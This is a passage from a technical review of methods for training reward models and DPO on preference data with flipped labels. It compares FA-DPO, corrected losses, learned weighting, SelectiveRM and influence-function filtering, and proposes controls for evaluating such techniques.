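If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the strength of that label's push is

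(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

When ε = 0, the push is the ordinary 1 − p. It is zero at ε = 50%, so the pair has no effect, and negative above 50%, so training moves towards the opposite label. For p = 50%, the push is 0.30 at ε = 20% and −0.30 at ε = 80%. FA-DPO can therefore drop or relabel pairs without a separate threshold for either.

The reported gains are large. The table gives accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs:

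| Model and share flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none | 68.2 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Pythia-1B, 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 |

FA-DPO does as well with 40% of the labels flipped as with 20%, which is suspicious for a method that has to cope with lost information. This is probably because of how the researchers created the flips. They scored every pair with a randomly initialized logistic model on the same kinds of features, adjusted it to reach the intended share, and flipped every pair that scored above 0.8. The flips followed a fixed rule, so a model that learned the rule could recover the original labels.

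The researchers made the task harder by limiting FA-DPO's flip model to the length features. Length was evidently enough, since accuracy on HH_Golden was still 98.8% with 40% of the comparisons flipped. However, they had removed the UltraFeedback pairs with the closest ratings, about 30% of the training data, which left few near-ties to confuse with flips.

The row without added flips is more informative about real errors, because the training data included the close pairs and the flip model used every feature. FA-DPO's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than DPO's. But when a language model judged the responses, FA-DPO's win rate against the starting model was 66.9% and DPO's was 67.0%.

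### Can one label per pair separate p from ε?

The paper supports FA-DPO with two theorems. The first shows that minimizing the corrected loss on flipped data gives the same model as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean data, if every pair's flip probability is correct. The second shows that the flip model converges quickly to the right answer if the preference probabilities are correct. Because each theorem assumes the other's conclusion, together they do not show that training can find both the flip probabilities and the preference probabilities from scratch.

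The labels for a single pair can't determine its flip rate. In the earlier example, a 77% share of labels for A was consistent with a flip rate of either zero or 20%. FA-DPO also allows flip rates above 50%, so the same share could mean that only 5% of careful annotators prefer A and 80% of the labels have flipped. If each pair has only one label, the dataset can't provide the 77% figure either. It can show at most how often labels favour one side across pairs that the model treats as similar.

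Separating p from ε therefore requires assumptions. If the whole dataset has one flip rate, the Bradley–Terry model provides some evidence, as in the example with good, fair and poor responses. If every pair can have its own rate, that evidence disappears, because each pair's rate can account for its own gap. Wu and colleagues likewise point out that in classification, noisy labels cannot identify a transition matrix that varies between examples without further assumptions.

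FA-DPO assumes that a few features determine the flip rate, but the same features can also affect genuine preferences. Suppose a reward model has learned from the rest of the data to prefer detailed answers, and 70% of the labels contradict it on pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. FA-DPO could estimate that 70% of those labels were flipped and train the model on the opposite labels. But people may want short answers to those prompts. Once the model has trained on the reversed labels, its predictions will support the high flip rate even more. The warm-up makes this less likely when the early model is mostly right, but it can't help if the early model is already biased toward detailed answers.

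A developer could limit the damage by capping the predicted flip rate at 50%, so that FA-DPO would at worst ignore a pair. The developer could also have experts relabel some pairs from the groups with the highest predicted rates to check whether those rates are believable.

### A correction designed for overestimated flip rates

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, published in July, propose a loss for reward models that does not need an accurate flip rate:

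loss = −log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

This is the forward loss minus log(1 + a). The missing constant doesn't affect training, but a developer who compares values of a by their held-out loss must add it back, because omitting it lowers the loss more for larger values of a.

Wang and colleagues make a new argument that overestimating ε does no harm. They prove that the loss still has the right optimum if the true flip rate is lower than the assumed one. They recommend a = 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%, and a rescaled loss that keeps the updates from becoming too small.

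The proof assumes that the preferred response is certainly better, so the correct margin is infinite and no finite margin is too large. The result fails for near-ties. With a = 0.8 and no flips, a pair on which annotators split 55 to 45 ends up at 95 to 5. Once the majority reaches 56%, the margin grows without limit. The order of the two responses stays correct, but the size of the margin no longer indicates how strongly people prefer one of them.

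At such high values of a, the method has little connection to the actual flip rate. As a approaches 1, the slope of the loss becomes proportional to σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is the slope of the term that ROPO adds to the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues' recommended setting is therefore close to a robust loss that gives the most weight to pairs the model scores almost equally.

That robust loss performed well in their experiments. They trained reward models for three epochs, used each one to pick the best of 20 responses, and had GPT-5 compare the pick with the starting model's normal output. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.2-3B:

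| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flipped | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 80.7 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 69.9 |
| Backward | 79.9 | 72.4 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.4 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, rescaled | 82.5 | 74.3 | 83.4 | 76.1 |

The advantage also held when flips were more likely on pairs with similar scores. On HH with 40% of labels flipped in this way, Qwen-3-1.7B won 54.6% of comparisons when trained with the new loss, 48.2% with backward correction and 46.0% with the ordinary loss.

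These tests provide little evidence about inflated margins, because best-of-20 uses only the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the scores of several responses to each prompt. With no added flips, the win rate rose from 55.0% to 60.3%. But they generated only two responses per prompt. GRPO normally divides score differences by their spread within the group, which for a pair removes the size of the margin and leaves only the order. An algorithm that uses the raw scores could behave differently.

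Training with the ordinary loss for three epochs also allowed more overfitting than a typical reward-model run would, so the gains may be smaller with one epoch.

### Learning weights instead of a flip rate

Qu and colleagues, also in July 2026, avoid estimating ε by learning how much weight to give each pair. They build on the idea that the right weights can undo the effect of flips. If 95% of careful annotators prefer A to B and the flip rate is 20%, A receives 77% of the labels. Giving each label for A 5.7 times the weight of a label for B restores the original 95 to 5 ratio.

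A small network sets the weights from the difference and the sum of the two implicit scores. To train it, Qu and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Make a trial update of the language model with the current weights.
2. Translate some prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged.
3. Check whether the updated model ranks the responses to a reworded prompt as it does for the original, using only pairs on which it is at least 60% confident.
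4. Adjust the weights in the direction that makes these rankings more consistent, then make the real update.

The method needs no clean labels, but its main theorem assumes idealized conditions and covers a version that checks the trial update against clean preferences. Checking for consistency is a weaker test, because a model that always prefers the longer response gives the same ranking for every rewording of a prompt and would not be penalized.

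Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA for one epoch and had GPT-5.1 compare its responses with those of ordinary DPO. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons won, with ties counted separately:

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped | HH, 20% flipped | HH, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 14.1 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 13.1 |
| Robust DPO | 45.4 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 41.4 |
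| Weight equal to σ(Δ) | 55.0 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 37.5 |
| Learned weights | 61.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 40.6 |

On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave correctly labelled pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups. This matches the drop in the last column.

With 20% of labels flipped, weighting each pair by the model's own probability for its label, without learning the weights, achieved much of the gain. Using clean labels for the check did not reliably improve on the consistency test. It won 62.6% of comparisons on summaries with 40% flipped, but only 58.9% on HH with 20% flipped. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

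Adapting the method to a reward model would require changing its inputs. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the difference would be safe to use, but their sum is partly arbitrary. The same problem affects the average score in FA-DPO.

### Choosing ε for a reward model

An estimate that is too low does much less harm than one that is too high. The table assumes a true flip rate of 10% and shows where the model's probability settles when the developer uses a different value:

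| Careful annotators who prefer A | ε = 0 | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% | 77% | 80% | 90% | certainty |
| 95% | 86% | 90% | 95% | certainty | certainty |

For reinforcement learning on raw scores, the safest choice is therefore the forward loss with a flip rate from the lower end of the range that relabelling suggests. If relabelling by two experts gives an estimate of 15% with a standard error of three points, 10% is reasonable. The correction probably won't make a large difference in one epoch, because a short run may end before the corrected margins have grown much.

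For best-of-N, an exact correction matters less, because uniform flips below 50% don't change which response the majority prefers in any pair. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a high value of a can still help by reducing the influence of labels that strongly disagree with the model's predictions. The developer should then treat a as a setting to tune, not as an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

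## Testing whether a technique helped

A reward model that scores higher after filtering or loss correction may have improved for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. For example, dropping pairs shortens training, and a corrected loss can widen the gap between two responses' scores without changing which one scores higher. Published comparisons rarely separate these effects, so a developer needs controls to tell them apart.

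### The broadest benchmark

Pan and colleagues compared 15 established noisy-label methods with ordinary training and with their own method, SelectiveRM. Each training example was a single response labelled good or bad, and they flipped 20% of the labels. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the prediction and the true label of 0 or 1:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
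|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| CSGN, the best transition method | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| ILDE, the best other baseline | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

CSGN models how the wrong labels arise, and ILDE softens the labels. The paper's other statistics imply that a model predicting the average for every HelpSteer response would have an error of about 0.091. Ordinary training did only slightly better, and co-teaching and forward correction improved little on ordinary training.

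SelectiveRM trains a reward model by matching labels to predictions. Matching one response's label to the model's prediction for another carries a penalty, which is the squared distance between the two responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) plus the loss between the label and the prediction. A label therefore has a low-penalty match if it is close to the model's prediction for that response or a very similar one. An algorithm called partial optimal transport matches a fixed share of the labels with the lowest total penalty and leaves out the rest. The model then trains only on the matches. For example, suppose a rude answer is labeled "good", but the model gives low scores to it and to similar answers. The label probably stays unmatched, because only dissimilar answers have predictions close to it.

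This amounts to small-loss selection with extra evidence from similar responses. It has the same weakness, because a memorized label matches the prediction for its own response with almost no penalty. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. A version that left labels out without comparing embeddings had an error of 0.065 on HelpSteer and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues used a Cleanlab estimate of the flip rate to set the share of labels to match.

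They also trained policies with some of the reward models, for 20 steps of GRPO. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the policies' responses to three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful content. These are the percentages of safe responses for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.7 | 21.7 | 65.8 |
| CSGN | 73.0 | 21.9 | 66.8 |
| ILDE | 74.0 | 25.5 | 67.1 |
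| SelectiveRM | 74.5 | 26.8 | 68.4 |

For Llama-2-7B, SelectiveRM scored 1.2, 3.6 and 1.3 points higher than ordinary training. The HarmBench test had 2,000 prompts, so each Qwen score has a standard error of about one point, not counting variation between training runs. The tests also contained no harmless requests, so a policy would not have lost points for refusing too much.

The benchmark is weak evidence about reward models trained on comparisons, because it trained small networks on frozen embeddings of single responses for up to 600 epochs. Pan and colleagues did not test the pairwise loss or training in a single pass. They argue that preference errors vary from example to example, but in their experiments the chance of a label being flipped depended only on the example's class.

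MSE also combines errors in the order of the scores with errors in their size. With 20% of labels flipped in each class, a network that learned the recorded label frequencies perfectly would predict 0.8 for every good response and 0.2 for every bad one. It would rank every good response above every bad one and still have an MSE of 0.04. Some of the differences in the first table may therefore not matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order. Forward correction should remove this error in size, but its MSE on HelpSteer was still 0.080, so either the effect was small or the estimated flip rates were poor.

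### What to measure

The usual measure is accuracy on ordinary held-out labels, which changes little when training labels are swapped. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model, DeBERTa, was still more than 61% accurate with 30% of the labels swapped, although its average margin had already halved at 16%. At a swap rate of 10%, the model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of those changes cancelled out.

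Comparing two models only on the pairs they order differently is much more sensitive than comparing their overall accuracies. Wu's test set had 8,552 pairs. If two models each order about two thirds of them correctly, the difference between two independent accuracy figures has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop of 0.9 points could easily be chance. But the two models disagreed on only about 970 pairs, and the model trained on swapped labels got about 77 more of these wrong than right. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 61 only one time in twenty. McNemar's test, which formalizes this calculation, detected a 10% swap rate in 64% of Wu's model comparisons and a 20% rate in all of them.

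The average margin is more sensitive than accuracy, but memorization also increases it, so a larger margin isn't necessarily better. Luo and colleagues measured the size and order of the margins separately in simulations where they knew the true preferences. With random flips, backward correction reduced the overall error from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle between the true and estimated preferences stayed at 0.38. The correction had improved the size of the margins but not their order. Best-of-N depends only on order, so a developer should rely on accuracy on relabelled pairs. Reinforcement learning on raw scores also depends on size, so it is worth collecting several votes on some pairs and checking the margins against them. For example, a pair on which careful annotators split 60 to 40 should have a margin of about 0.4.

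Researchers should also report accuracy separately for pairs in which the shorter response is better. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, the labels carried no information about quality, but the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length.

To measure memorization, researchers can deliberately swap some training labels, find the share of swapped labels the model reproduces, and subtract a baseline. The baseline is the share it matches on held-out pairs with labels swapped in the same way. For example, a model that orders 70% of unseen pairs correctly would match about 30% of swapped labels even if it had never trained on them. If it matches 45% of the swapped training labels, memorization accounts for roughly 15 percentage points.

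Knowing which labels were flipped also lets researchers measure a filter's precision, the share of flagged pairs whose labels were flipped, and its recall, the share of flipped pairs that it flagged. A random filter's precision equals the flip rate, so 30% precision is good if 10% of labels are flipped but no better than chance if 30% are. In simulations where only clear pairs had flipped labels, Luo and colleagues' method had a recall of 95% and a precision of 91%. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped at random, recall was only about 30% and precision was between 24% and 50%. The method also flagged 11% to 13% of the unflipped pairs.

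A better policy doesn't prove that a method found the flips. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair's loss between the recorded label, the opposite label and a tie, depending on the current margin. Luo and colleagues compared this method with their own. The win rates below are against DPO trained for the same number of epochs on unflipped labels, and the last two rows give the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped pairs:

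| | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO, win rate | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, win rate | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO, correction on flipped pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Luo and colleagues, correction on flipped pairs | 26% | 43% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections were applied to flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its policies were just as good. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 53.8 and 52.8. Much of their benefit must therefore come from something other than finding the injected flips. Softening labels in general is not enough to explain this benefit, because label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in the same experiment. However, Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished model, and the corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training.

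### Finding flips with influence functions

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for flipped labels by asking how each training pair affects the loss on a small trusted set. An influence function estimates how that loss would change if the pair had slightly more weight in training:

influence = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the pair's own loss, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. The model's weights would move in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ. If moving that way raises the loss on the trusted set, the influence is positive and the label is suspect.

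Inverting H exactly is impossible for a large language model, so Min and colleagues use an approximation that needs only each pair's gradient. They compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took about a minute and a half.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA for four epochs on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, after flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. Influence scores separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that a random flipped pair looks more suspect than a random unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Other scores reached about 0.6, including the model's confidence in each label, which ranks pairs in the same order as the loss. When the flips favoured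 flattering responses, influence scores reached 0.71. The loss may have been less informative because the model memorized labels over four epochs. But a model that had learned to prefer longer responses would also give the length-based flips a low loss, so a loss-based filter would miss them, whereas a trusted set without that bias can expose them.

Min and colleagues also tried the method on unaltered labels. People checked the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones:

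| Pairs checked | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Reversing all the suspect labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, so influence scores are better for choosing pairs to recheck than for automatic relabelling. The random sample suggests that about 13% of the labels are wrong, with a standard error of three percentage points. Cleanlab had flagged three times that share of HH-RLHF.

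As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the trusted pairs came from HelpSteer2. The method also worked best when the trusted set targeted a particular bias. Min and colleagues looked for labels that favoured length by using trusted pairs whose preferred response was short. A developer therefore has to suspect the bias beforehand. A trusted set containing only such pairs could also make correct labels for long responses look harmful. The final test set must exclude the trusted pairs used to find flipped labels.

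### A test in eight steps

The controls below are in the order a developer would set them up:

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Relabel held-out pairs | The model improved, when it only copies the annotators' errors better |
| 2. Tune a one-epoch baseline | The technique beat ordinary training, when it only beat badly tuned training |
| 3. Equalize compute | The technique helped, when any use of the extra compute would have |
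| 4. Drop as many pairs at random | The filter found bad labels, when training on fewer pairs was enough |
| 5. Let one model select its own data | Exchanging data helped, when any low-loss filter would have |
| 6. Repeat with several seeds | The technique helped, when one run was lucky |
| 7. Inject uniform and pair-dependent flips | The technique handles labelling errors in general, when it handles only one pattern |
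| 8. Train on unaltered data | The technique works on real errors, when it works only on artificial ones |

Whoever relabels the held-out pairs should not see the original labels. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses and then explain some of their choices. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected response as the one the person had chosen. People noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. A checker who sees an existing label might accept it just as easily. The labels should also be hidden from language models used as checkers. When Wu told 13 models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched to it 91% of the time.

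The test set has to be fairly large. If two models order 11% of pairs differently, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 500 relabelled pairs and 0.7 with 2,000.

The baseline needs its own search over learning rates. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, changing only the learning rate moved a two-epoch reward model's score by more than ten points, a larger change than most gains reported for noisy-label techniques. One epoch of training is the right starting point for the baseline, because overfitting in later epochs, like the second-epoch collapse at Cohere, can make almost any regularizer look good.

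A comparison at equal compute should count everything used to produce the final model, including ensembles, scoring passes and tuning runs. The methods also need equal access to outside knowledge. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on the results. The best method dropped a pair when most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. Those models had learned from other data, and one had 70 billion parameters, so a method that uses only the noisy dataset would be at a disadvantage.

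A method that ignores the labels shows most clearly why filters need a random-dropping control. Yeh and Li kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts in each dataset. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs, the policy trained on this selection earned an average reward of 6.72, compared with 6.00 for the full dataset. But its training took about 94 updates instead of 2,500, so shorter training may have helped as much as better prompts. On UltraFeedback, the same method scored slightly below the full dataset. Yeh and Li's main comparison has no random-dropping control, so it cannot show how much of any filter's gain came from removing bad labels. A filter that drops 20% of the pairs should be compared with dropping 20% at random and training for the same number of updates.

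Self-selection is needed only when several models choose each other's data. Collaborative reward modeling works this way, and self-selection produced about a third of its gain.

Yeh and Li's results also show why repeated runs matter. For one filter, they tried dropping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF, and the average rewards were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. These rewards follow no steady trend and their differences may be mostly noise, yet the main comparison reports the best of the four. The share to drop should be chosen on separate validation data. Three seeds are a minimum, and each should redraw the injected label flips as well as the order of the data. Even with three seeds, Luo and colleagues' win rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points when 30% of labels were flipped.

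For pair-dependent flips, it is useful to test one condition that swaps labels on close pairs and another that favours the longer response. It is hard to predict which pattern will do the most damage. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the smallest margins or on those with the largest. DeBERTa then ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels when the swaps were on small-margin pairs, but only 23% when they were on large-margin pairs. This is surprising, because flips distort the observed preference most on clear pairs, and Li and colleagues found flips on close pairs fairly harmless in one of their robot tasks. The injected pattern should also differ from the one the technique assumes, but the two matched in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

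Results on unaltered data can contradict a conclusion drawn from injected flips. Reversing an injected flip always restores the original label, but some real pairs have no good label to restore. Yeh and Li generally got better policies by dropping suspect pairs than by reversing their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores of most of the six reward models raised the average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing those labels lowered it to 3.2. In a sample from HelpSteer2, many of the suspect pairs had vague prompts that led to two poor responses, and some of the suspect labels were correct. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* had found reversal useful for the most suspect pairs in HH-RLHF, so the better choice may depend on the dataset and on how many pairs the filter flags.

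On unaltered data, precision and recall are unknown unless someone relabels a sample, so the policy's quality matters more as evidence. A win rate can overstate the improvement if it counts ties as wins, as Yeh and Li's win-tie rate does, because two equally good policies can then both score well above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 58% against no cleaning, but ten of them had a lower average reward.

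Comparing the baseline, the technique, random dropping and self-selection under uniform flips, pair-dependent flips and no added flips takes 36 runs, with three seeds per combination. To save compute, a developer can do the runs with injected flips on a model of about a billion parameters and use the full-size model only for unaltered data. If the budget allows only one control besides the baseline on the full-size model, random dropping is the most useful when the technique is a filter.
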